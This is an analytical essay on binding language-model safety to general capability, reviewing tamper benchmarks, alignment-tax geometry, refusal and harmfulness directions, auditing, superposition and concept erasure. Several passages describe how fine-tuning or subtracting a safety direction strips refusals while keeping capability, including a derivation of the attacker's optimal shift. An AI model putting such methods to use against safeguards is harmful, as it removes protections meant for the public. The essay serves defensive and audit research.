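# Entangling AI Safety with Capability: The Costs to Performance and Auditability

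## How binding safety to capability is meant to work, and what it might cost

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. It usually comes after the model has learned most of what it knows, and it is easy to undo. Anyone who has a copy of the model can train it a little further on examples they choose (fine-tuning) and get a model that complies with almost anything and is otherwise about as able as before. One proposed remedy is to entangle safety with capability by building the model so that its safe behaviour relies on the same internal machinery as its general abilities. An attempt to remove the safe behaviour would then break those abilities too.

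Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how little capability models currently lose when their safeguards are removed. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. They counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. All 21 models, including five with extra defences, still scored above 0.74 on a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1. The models were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters, but preliminary runs on models of 32 and 70 billion gave similar figures.

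The damage can also be accidental. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that harmless training data can weaken refusals, and that a small amount of harmful data weakens them further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Attackers undo standard safeguards within dozens of training steps, and the best purpose-built defences last several hundred steps in independent tests. Filters outside the model don't protect open-weight models, because users can switch them off.

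### Parameters, activations and gradients

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, layer by layer. The activations for each word or piece of a word at each layer form a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions.

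A direction in that space is an arrow along which the point can move, and some directions correspond to recognisable behaviour. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, uses the example of a question that a model could answer with a pro-Putin, neutral or anti-Putin slant. The model's internal state just before a pro-Putin answer differs from its state before a neutral one by roughly the same vector, whatever the question. Adding that vector to the model's activations makes the answer more pro-Putin, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Researchers call this steering. A refusal direction is a direction that strongly influences whether the model declines a request.

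A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. For example, two non-parallel arrows lying on a table span its whole surface. Principal angles measure how much two subspaces overlap. An angle of 0 degrees means they share a direction, and if every angle is 90 degrees, they are perpendicular.

The training program measures the model's error on some examples and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that error. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient, and the program uses it to move all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model has two tasks, A and B, with gradients *g*_A and *g*_B. A small step of size η that improves A changes the error on B by about −η(*g*_A · *g*_B). If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, B also improves. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and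 B gets worse, which is called gradient interference. If they are at right angles, B hardly changes. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure later, on a smaller set of examples.

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information a model's activations contain. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, but the model may not use it.

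### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers make it safer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score after. If a model fell from 70 points to 66, its alignment tax would be 4 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the added complexity of the training process, on the reasonable grounds that developers skip methods that are a nuisance to run.

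Surveys disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as unavoidable, and cites work on a reasoning model in which better safety came with larger losses elsewhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, argues that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. The second view fits the results better, because at least one method nearly eliminates the tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes the loss to the safety gradient, which overwrites abilities the model already has. Its method restricts safety updates to directions at right angles to the subspace that general abilities occupy. It beat existing methods on seven safety tests with almost no loss on seven capability tests.

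That method preserves capability by keeping safety separate from it, but the same separation may let an attacker remove the safeguard without damaging the model's abilities. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for the capability lost when the two overlap. It assumes that the model represents concepts as directions, and defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace. For a single direction, this is the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the subspace: 1 at 0 degrees, one half at 45, and 0 at 90. On this account, the overlap meant to protect the safeguard also increases the loss of capability.

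### The case for entangling

The main argument against a clean separation, made in the column in Communications of the ACM, is that better alignment may make a model easier to misalign. Alignment training sharpens the model's distinction between good and bad. Once that distinction is separate from everything else the model represents, an adversary can flip it and leave the rest unchanged. In a weakly aligned model, good and bad states are mixed together, so pushing them along a single direction works less reliably.

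The column describes two other routes to the same end: jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's training, and "value editors", which are second models that rewrite the first one's answers to fit other values. Entanglement is aimed only at tampering with the model itself. It would do nothing about a value editor, which never touches the original model's internals, and its effect on jailbreaks is unclear. The column argues from examples and calls for other researchers to formalise the paradox and test it.

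A proposal posted online goes further by trying to engineer overlap between values and abilities. Its training scheme alternates between ordinary learning and rounds of consolidation. In each round, the model generates new situations in which values matter and trains on them, while a penalty protects the weights most important to value-consistent behaviour. The model then learns to reproduce its own behaviour from slightly disturbed weights, which is meant to spread the values across the network. Each round is expected to tie the values to the abilities the model has gained since the last one, until nobody can bypass the values without reducing general performance.

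Nobody has tested this scheme. The author disclaims being a researcher, and the forum that received the post rejected it, but the post is still useful as a clear statement of the idea. The author acknowledges that the component methods may pull the model's representations in different directions, which might produce denser overlap with no particular connection to values. The author also worries that the scheme would preserve whatever values the training instilled, including subtly wrong ones. A developer who later discovered the mistake would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

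Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) offer a different kind of support in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They studied filters that screen a model's prompts or answers from outside the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they proved that for some models no efficient prompt filter can tell dangerous prompts from innocent ones, and that filtering answers can also be intractable. They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

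The theorems show that such models exist, but not that filters fail on the models people use. The researchers concede that the models in their main construction behave in a contrived way. The theorems also do not show where inside a model the judgment should sit, because they apply neither to a thoroughly entangled network nor to a self-contained safety component with full access to the model's computations. They therefore support putting judgment inside the model, but not the stronger conclusion that safety and capability should share subspaces.

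### Four meanings of entanglement

Papers use the word for at least four different conditions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

When activations overlap, safety-related and ordinary inputs produce activity along the same directions. Researchers can check for this by measuring the angles between the two sets of directions, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* reports such overlap in existing models. But the overlap can be partial, which leaves any part of a safety direction outside the capability subspace open to editing.

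Shared weights means that the same parameters serve both safety and capability. This happens almost automatically in an ordinary network, since most parameters help process every input, but it offers little protection. The 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tampered with presumably shared weights, and small changes to those weights still removed the refusals while leaving the abilities in place.

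When gradients are coupled, training that changes one function also changes the other. A defender wants a coupling in which every step that weakens safety also raises the error on useful tasks. "Self-destructing" models are an attempt to build something like this. Coupling can also change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature makes the directions on which safety depends shift as the parameters move, so a defence fitted to the starting point can fail later. The same curvature could presumably loosen a coupling that a developer had built in deliberately.

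Functional dependence, the strongest condition, means that the model cannot do the task without the safety-relevant computation. For example, a chemistry assistant has to work out what a reaction would produce both to give a good answer and to recognise that the product is poisonous, so deleting that calculation would ruin both. But the decision to decline is a separate, later step, and the assistant can do the chemistry without it.

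### Information and mechanism

The chemistry example depends on a distinction between separable information and a separable mechanism, either of which a model can have without the other. Safety information is separable if a classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal state. A safety mechanism is separable if someone can alter or remove the part that produces safe behaviour without much loss of other abilities.

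*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* offers direct evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model. The researchers compared activations at two points in the prompt. Activations at the last word of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the end of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and compared it with the refusal direction.

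Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the two apart from refusals alone. They appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In reply to a reader, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may control whether the model produces refusal words rather than any fuller notion of declining.

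They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, but the models' activations still marked those instructions as harmful. This makes entanglement more demanding, because even if a developer tightly bound the recognition of harm to general understanding, an attacker could still remove the refusals that depend on it. *HARC* (2026) responds by fine-tuning models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions move together. That may make jailbreaks harder, but both directions belong to safety, so coupling them does not tie either one to capability.

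Refusal is also only one part of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that finding localised refusal components in particular models does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

### What an auditor has to do

Auditability here means how well an examiner can do four jobs, and entanglement affects them differently.

An auditor has to find the safety mechanism, which is easier when it is a single refusal direction. If developers have deliberately spread the mechanism across the network, the auditor has no obvious place to start.

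The auditor then has to test the component by altering it. If switching it off makes the model comply with harmful requests but leaves its other answers unchanged, the component probably helped the model refuse those requests. If the model's general competence also falls, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the change removed a safeguard or damaged the model more broadly.

The mechanism also needs checking after the model changes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning makes safety-related representations drift and distorts their geometry. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes estimating the risk before fine-tuning, tracking how far the updates project onto safety-relevant directions during it, and auditing the same quantities afterwards. This requires someone to have identified those directions. Entanglement might help here, if the binding were real, because an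 auditor could infer from a model's intact abilities that its safety was intact too. The auditor would need strong independent evidence of the binding before relying on that inference.

The remaining task is to measure what the model could do without the safeguard. Developers often do this with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. In an entangled design, it might be impossible to derive such a version from the released model, or the version might be damaged, and testing a damaged version would understate the danger. In *TamperBench*, when Hossain and colleagues maximised harmful compliance with no limit on lost ability, one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on the general knowledge test. It complied with harmful requests, but it was no longer a good guide to what a careful attacker could obtain. Developers of open-weight models seldom report even the simpler test,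 adversarial fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model with published results from such a test, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every attempt to use a protected resource, such as a file, against the rules on who may use it. NIST's *general reference monitor concept* traces the idea to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The American standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and testing".

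Entanglement is meant to meet the tamperproof and always-invoked requirements. If the safety computation is part of how the model does everything, it runs every time and is hard to remove. But this makes the smallness requirement harder to meet, because a mechanism that extends through the whole network is as large as the network, and nobody can yet verify a whole network completely. An examiner can test an outside filter separately, but whoever controls the computer can disable it. An operating system can meet all the requirements because it keeps the monitor out of reach of the programs it governs, but a downloaded model has no protected place to put a monitor.

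Where the developer or operator keeps control of the system, the modular design looks much better. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for safety layers that engineers can verify and update independently of the robot's main model, and that the model cannot bypass when it acts. They object that building safety into the model leaves nothing to stop a dangerous movement when the model makes a mistake. Their argument concerns the robot's own errors, whereas entanglement is mainly a response to people tampering with the system.

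Whether entanglement is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much it reduces performance. Hossain and colleagues give a reason for concern, though it comes from TAR, a defence that was not designed as entanglement. TAR trains a model against simulated tampering, and it lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any attack, the model scored about 0.18 on the general knowledge test with TAR, compared with 0.45 without it. About 8 percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

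It also depends on how much auditability the design gives up and which of the four jobs that affects. If an attacker's usual tools can no longer separate safety from capability, the training may have removed the separation or only hidden it from those tools. If it is only hidden, a different method or a longer fine-tuning run could recover it.

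## Theory of when shared directions cost capability

Young's proposed tax rate is part of a broader geometric theory of safety training. The theory gives the most safety a developer can add for any chosen change in capability. The same geometry also gives how much safety an attacker can remove.

### The frontier

Young works with the activations at one layer of a language model, which form a vector of *d* numbers. The safety direction, *v*, is a vector of length 1 in the same space. The further the activations lie along it, the more safety-relevant content they carry. The capability direction, *c*, also has length 1 and is the direction in which a small shift in the activations would most improve the model's score on some ability, such as arithmetic. The angle between *v* and *c* is α.

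Safety training shifts the activations by some vector δ. Developers usually penalise a model during this training for drifting far from its original behaviour, and Young turns the penalty into a limit on the length of δ, called the change budget *B*. The safety gain, ΔS, is the component of δ along *v*. The capability change, ΔC, is the component of δ along *c*, and is positive when capability improves.

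Suppose a developer settles on a value of ΔC and wants as much safety as possible. Only the plane that contains both arrows matters, because movement outside it uses up the budget without affecting either score. The choice of ΔC fixes how far δ goes along *c*. That leaves a length of √(B² − ΔC²) for movement at right angles to *c*. Each unit of movement along *c* raises safety by cos α, and each unit at right angles to it raises safety by sin α. The best result is therefore:

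ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

This curve is the frontier, and Young proves that some shift reaches it for every ΔC within the budget. With *B* = 1 and no change in capability, the formula reduces to ΔS = sin α. If the arrows are at 90 degrees, the developer gets the full safety gain of 1. At 60 degrees the gain is still 0.87, so a moderate overlap reduces it only a little. At 30 degrees it is 0.50, and at 0 degrees it is zero.

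A real model has many capabilities, whose directions together span the capability subspace. If all the capabilities are held fixed, the safety gain is *B*√(1 − τ), where τ is the tax rate. With a single capability at 60 degrees to the safety direction, τ is 0.25 and the gain is 0.87*B*, as before.

Young points out that the joint tax rate for several capabilities can be less than the sum of their separate rates when the capabilities overlap. It can also be much more. Suppose one capability is at 90 degrees to *v* and a second, in the same plane, is at 60 degrees. Their separate rates are 0 and 0.25, but together they span the plane, which includes *v*, so the joint rate is 1. Someone who tested one capability at a time would conclude that safety was nearly independent of both.

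Young reports no experiments. The theory fits several earlier results, including results from null-space training, which is designed to hold ΔC at zero. But Young does not count these results as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them too.

### What the same angle gives an attacker

Young does not analyse an attacker who wants to remove a safeguard, but the result follows from the same geometry. If the attacker deletes *v* by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, the part of *c* along *v* disappears too, and the rest of *c* has length sin α. At 60 degrees the capability direction keeps 0.87 of its length, and at 30 degrees 0.50. These match the developer's figures because both measure the part of one direction that is perpendicular to the other.

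An attacker who can shift the activations freely does better by moving them at right angles to *c*, in the opposite direction from the developer. This lowers safety by *B* sin α and leaves capability unchanged. In this theory, an attacker can lower safety without changing capability by as much as a developer can raise it, so a design that prevents one also prevents the other.

In practice, the developer and the attacker have different budgets, because the developer's comes from a training penalty that an attacker can switch off. To remove the same amount of safety without changing capability, an attacker needs a shift twice as long at 30 degrees as at 90, and nearly six times as long at 10 degrees. A longer shift is more likely to cause damage that the theory doesn't account for.

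### The sign problem

At an angle of 0 degrees, cos α is 1 and sin α is 0, so the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, and safety and capability rise and fall together. Young, however, treats angles near 0 as the hard case, in which any safety gain comes at "nearly one-to-one capability cost". Under the formula, that conflict occurs near 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC.

The table shows both sides of the range, with *B* = 1. The last column gives the change in capability if the developer uses the whole budget to increase safety.

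| Angle between *v* and *c* | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability fixed | Capability change at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.87 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The tax rate is a squared quantity, so it is the same at an angle of 60 degrees as at 120. It measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but not whether the link is harmful. Young proves a result about "negative tax", in which improving capability helps safety, so the mathematics allows for the favourable case, and the mistake is in describing a high tax rate as a loss.

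Whether entanglement hurts or helps an attacker depends on its sign. Near 0 degrees, removing safety also lowers capability, which is what a defender wants, but near 180 degrees it raises capability, so the attacker gets a model that is more capable as well as compliant. Only the first case fits Young's suggestion that entangled models should be harder to misuse because the representations behind an ability also trigger the model's safety features. A developer who aimed for a high τ without checking the sign could end up helping the attacker.

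The signs of the overlaps with reasoning also matter when there are several safety goals. Suppose the directions for harmlessness and helpfulness are perpendicular, with one at 60 degrees to reasoning and the other at 120. If the developer holds reasoning fixed, the remaining parts of the two directions are only about 71 degrees apart. Young concludes that preserving a capability in this way improves the trade-off between the goals, but this depends on dividing each gain by the length of the remaining part of its direction. Without that rescaling, and with *B* = 1, the largest equal gain on both goals is 0.71 whether or not reasoning is fixed. If both directions are instead at 60 degrees to reasoning, fixing reasoning cuts the largest equal gain from 0.71 to 0.50.

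### Overlap from crowding and overlap from the task

Unrelated features can overlap slightly just because a model has too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as what language the text is in or whether it mentions a month. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and language models appear to store many more features than that, which is called superposition.

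If unrelated capabilities point in random directions, the squared overlap of each one with *v* averages 1/*d*. Forty such capabilities would add about 0.01 to the tax rate in a model 4,000 dimensions wide, and half as much in a model twice as wide. Young shows that this part of the tax vanishes as models get wider, unless the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width.

Overlap can also come from the tasks themselves, in which case making the model wider does not remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation: working out what a reader believes, choosing a framing that will move them and anticipating their objections. A capability whose direction has a built-in overlap of 0.5 with *v* adds 0.25 to the tax rate however wide the model is. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Marine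 biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because they rarely appear together, whereas the days of the week share them because their order matters.

A defence that relied on crowding would therefore weaken as models grew wider. It would also be unreliable at any width, because random overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive, so removing safety would help about as many unrelated capabilities as it harmed. Overlap that comes from the tasks would remain in wider models, but a developer cannot choose which tasks have it. Young's theorem does not cover training that deliberately adds overlap where neither crowding nor the task produces it.

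The persuasion example is also limited evidence. Persuasion and manipulation may use the same skills, but the direction that makes a model refuse to manipulate someone could be separate from the directions for those skills. The experiments that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction make this a real possibility.

Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of different widths. If the tax falls towards zero as width increases, the overlap came from crowding, and if it levels off above zero, the overlap is built in. The trends that Canale (2026) collects in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* do not show which explanation is right. In one set of models, training on human feedback reduced capability below about 10 billion parameters but improved it at 13 and 52 billion. In another, the tax on one language test did not depend on model size. The improvement in the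 larger models is a negative tax, which a squared rate cannot represent. Larger models also usually have more layers, not just more width, so the trend does not isolate crowding as the cause.

### Superposition and its effect on performance

Sharing directions can improve a model's overall performance even though it causes interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this happens in very small networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. One experiment had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

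For a network without any non-linear step, the error has roughly this form, where *W*ᵢ is the arrow for feature *i* and *I*ᵢ is the feature's importance:

Error ≈ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The first sum is the penalty for features that the network fails to store. The second is interference, the false signal that one feature produces in another when their directions overlap. In a purely linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. It starts to help when the network sets negative values to zero, because this removes negative interference when only one feature is active. Rare features are seldom active together, so most of the remaining interference never occurs.

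On this account, sharing a direction reduces capability most when two features are often active together and the network has to tell them apart. A safety feature and the hazardous knowledge it guards fit this description, since a question about making a poison activates both. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks stored correlated features at right angles when there was room. With less room, the networks stored these features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one direction. If language models behave the same way, ordinary training in a wide model would tend to separate the features that a developer wants to entangle.

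Later work makes shared directions look less harmful to capability. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and recover lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. The networks used correlations between words. The arrow for "December" overlapped with the arrow for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network recover the other. The networks used correlations this way most when they had few dimensions, or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

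Overlap can therefore help when one feature is good evidence for another. Safety features only partly meet this condition. Most questions about chemistry are harmless, so a network in which chemistry activated the feature for harm would often mistake harmless questions for harmful ones, unless it had another way to tell them apart. It would then perform worse because it would refuse questions it should answer.

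Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, linked superposition to the drop in prediction error as models get larger. They used a toy network like the one from 2022 and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower error, because the extra interference added less error than leaving features out would have.

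Liu and colleagues also explained how the error depends on the network's width, *d*. When a network packs in far more directions than it has dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions cannot be less than about 1/√*d*. If the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, the typical squared overlap is about 1/*d*, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. Squared overlaps in the output layer roughly followed 1/*d*. The part of the error that depended on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

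At a width of 4,000, crowding typically gives two features a squared overlap of about 0.00025. A developer who forced a safety feature to within 60 degrees of a capability feature would create a squared overlap of at least 0.25, a thousand times as large. The small capability loss from ordinary superposition is therefore a poor guide to the loss from deliberate sharing.

The link between superposition and error is also less certain in full-size models than in toy ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the prediction depends on how common different features are, and that measurements of the output layer do not identify what drives the error in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) combines the width rule with a similar rule for depth. It finds that both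 rules are consistent with the Pythia family of models, but those models cover too narrow a range of sizes to be conclusive on their own.

The fitted curves also include some error that remains no matter how wide the model is, partly because language is unpredictable. This remaining error is unrelated to Young's irreducible tax, which concerns the overlap between safety and capability.

### Whether separation survives further training

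Young's geometry describes a model at one moment, while *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* addresses what happens during further training. Its theory concerns how the model's parameters move and starts from three conditions. First, safe behaviour is sensitive to only a few directions in parameter space, but very sensitive to those. Second, the gradient of the new task starts out almost perpendicular to these directions. Third, the gradient turns towards them as training moves the parameters, an effect the paper calls curvature coupling.

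If *g* is the gradient at the start and ∇*g* describes how it changes from place to place, then the parameters have moved after a short training time *t* by about:

−*t g* + ½ *t*² (∇*g*) *g*

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second does, so movement along them grows with *t*². Damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which means a safeguard could seem unaffected at first and then fail quickly.

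The paper describes this failure as inevitable only for models and tasks that meet all three conditions. Its experiments confirm that safety depends most strongly on a few directions in parameter space. They do not measure curvature coupling, which would have taken too much computation, or test the fourth-power law.

The experiments mainly test whether the harm from fine-tuning can be predicted by how much the weight change overlaps with the directions to which safety is most sensitive. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and another model rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen scored 3.86 and Llama 3.65. In full fine-tuning, the overlap distinguished most of the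 damaging datasets from the benign ones.

It did not do so reliably with LoRA, which uses less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights. The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its results include exceptions. For example, Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on the mathematics problems, slightly below its original 1.11. Because the researchers calculated overlap from the finished weight change, the correlation does not show whether training headed towards the sensitive directions from the start or curved into them later.

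*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how this sensitivity changes during training. It too found that safety depends on a few directions. The most important one accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety, compared with 27% for a science question test. But in most layers, safety training had made the model about a hundred times less sensitive along its most sensitive directions. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the sensitivity of safety in the last layer by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the science questions. The sharp dependence in the collapse theory may therefore develop partly during fine-tuning, mostly near the output.

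Guo and colleagues also compared harmless examples chosen for strong gradient conflict with safety, for weak conflict, or at random. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree, so initial gradient conflict cannot be the main cause of the damage. Across their experiments, the share of harmful requests that models answered rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%.

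Young's account does not explain that imbalance, because the angle between safety and capability is the same in both directions. If safety is much more sensitive than capability to the same parameter change, ordinary fine-tuning can destroy safety while barely affecting capability, even when they share weights.

Later drift also affects methods that protect capability by keeping the gradients perpendicular. *SAVeR²* (2026) adjusts each safety update so that it does not oppose reasoning, and proves that this removes the loss only to first order. Smaller second-order losses remain and can build up over many steps.

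### Limits of the theory

To derive the frontier, Young assumes that the model represents safety along one or a few directions. Ivanov and colleagues cite evidence that safety is less concentrated in Gemma2-2B-Instruct, where changing the model's refusal behaviour required switching off 2,538 features. When some of these features were inactive, backup features took over. In such a model, *v* might capture only part of the safeguard, and a measured angle of 60 degrees would describe only that part. Young also takes *v* as given, so the theory doesn't establish whether *v* represents the safe behaviour the developer intended.

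The results are also reliable only for small shifts. The capability direction is the slope of a score at the starting point, and a shift that doesn't change the score at first may lower it further on. Young acknowledges that the safety and capability directions may rotate under large changes. This matters most for the attacker who needs a shift nearly six times as long at 10 degrees, because a shift of that size may be well outside the range where the formula holds. The theory therefore can't be used to predict whether the model would still be useful afterwards.

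Finally, the frontier describes averages. A weight change shifts the activations by different amounts for different prompts, and Young replaces these shifts with their mean. A change that left average safety the same could make the model safer on half the prompts and less safe on the other half, which an attacker would use. Young expects the tax for safety against deliberate attack to be higher than the average-case formula gives, but does not calculate it.

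## Theory of what can be removed and what can only be hidden

Young's theory assumes that a safety direction exists and calculates how much capability a model loses when it is moved along that direction. A model that refuses some requests and answers others must represent the difference between them somewhere, so a developer can at best partly succeed in training a model that has no such direction for an attacker to find.

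### Why selective refusal needs separable information

Suppose a model is given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and it refuses 950 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones. Someone who saw only which requests it refused could label those harmful and the rest harmless, and would be right 95% of the time. The refusals come from the model's internal state, so someone with access to that state could run the remaining layers, see whether the model refuses, and label the requests the same way. The internal state therefore supports a classifier that is at least 95% accurate.

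This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which states that computing on data cannot add information about something else. When half the requests in a set are harmful, knowing whether a request is harmful provides one bit of information. The refusals in this example provide about 0.71 bits, so the state that produced them must contain at least that much. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for removing a concept from a model's activations, relies on the same inequality, which implies that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states contain information about it.

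The argument applies only to the whole state that determines the answer. Activations at a single word in a single layer may not be enough, because later layers also use information from other words. The argument also proves only that some classifier exists. That classifier may be as complicated as the rest of the network, so a linear probe could still fail.

The argument does not apply to a model that refuses everything, answers everything, or lacks the dangerous knowledge. A model that never learned how to make a poison does not need to recognise questions about it. But if a developer wants the model to answer harmless questions and decline harmful ones, the model must keep the information that distinguishes them, and only the mechanism that acts on this information can become inseparable from the model's abilities. An auditor therefore always has something to look for, but the information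 is less useful to an attacker, who usually knows which requests are harmful and wants to know how to stop the model refusing them.

### Removing information from linear classifiers

Although the information must exist, a developer can hide it from simple classifiers. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor does better than giving the same answer every time if and only if the average activation vector for harmful requests equals the average for harmless ones.

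The result applies to convex losses. A loss is a score for how wrong a prediction is, and it is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex. The proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. With a convex loss, its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. The predictor therefore does no better than if every request were at the average of its class. If the class averages coincide, it does no better than a predictor that gives every request the same answer.

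LEACE makes the average activation the same for every class by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deleting the directions that correlate with the label, and reversing the rescaling. With two classes, it deletes at most one direction. Of all linear edits that equalise these averages, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

The drop in a model's performance after a concept is erased roughly measures how much its abilities depend on that concept. The researchers removed gender from the activations that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession then fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits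 per byte of text, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69.

### The XOR example

A four-point example shows what linear erasure leaves behind. Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers, and the request's class depends on whether their signs match. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern.

| First number | Second number | Product | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
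| +1 | +1 | +1 | Harmful |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Harmful |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Harmless |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | Harmless |

Both classes average to (0, 0), so the best linear predictor under a convex loss is a constant. But the product of the two numbers separates the classes perfectly. A layer that computed this product and stored it as a third number would make the classes linearly separable again.

Even when two classes have equal averages, a straight line can sometimes separate them better than chance, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A line can put three of the four points on the correct side, and it can do better on other data. Suppose every harmless request sits at 0, while nine in ten harmful requests sit at −1 and the rest at +9. Both classes average 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. An ordinary linear probe trained with cross-entropy would not find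 this threshold and would output a constant instead.

A developer trying to entangle safety with capability might penalise a model whenever a linear probe detects harmful requests from its activations, and stop when the probe fails. *LEACE* leaves open whether training would get around the penalty by storing the concept of harmfulness in a completely nonlinear way. If it did, the probe would fail even though the model still used the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

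### Information depends on who is reading

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that captures this difference. Usable information is what an observer with limited computation can extract. The definition starts from a set of predictors, *V*, that the observer is able to use:

Usable information = (lowest loss without seeing the data) − (lowest loss after seeing the data)

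Both losses are the average negative log probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer, and both minima are over predictors in *V*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. In the XOR example, the usable information about harm is 0 bits for linear predictors and 1 bit for predictors that can multiply.

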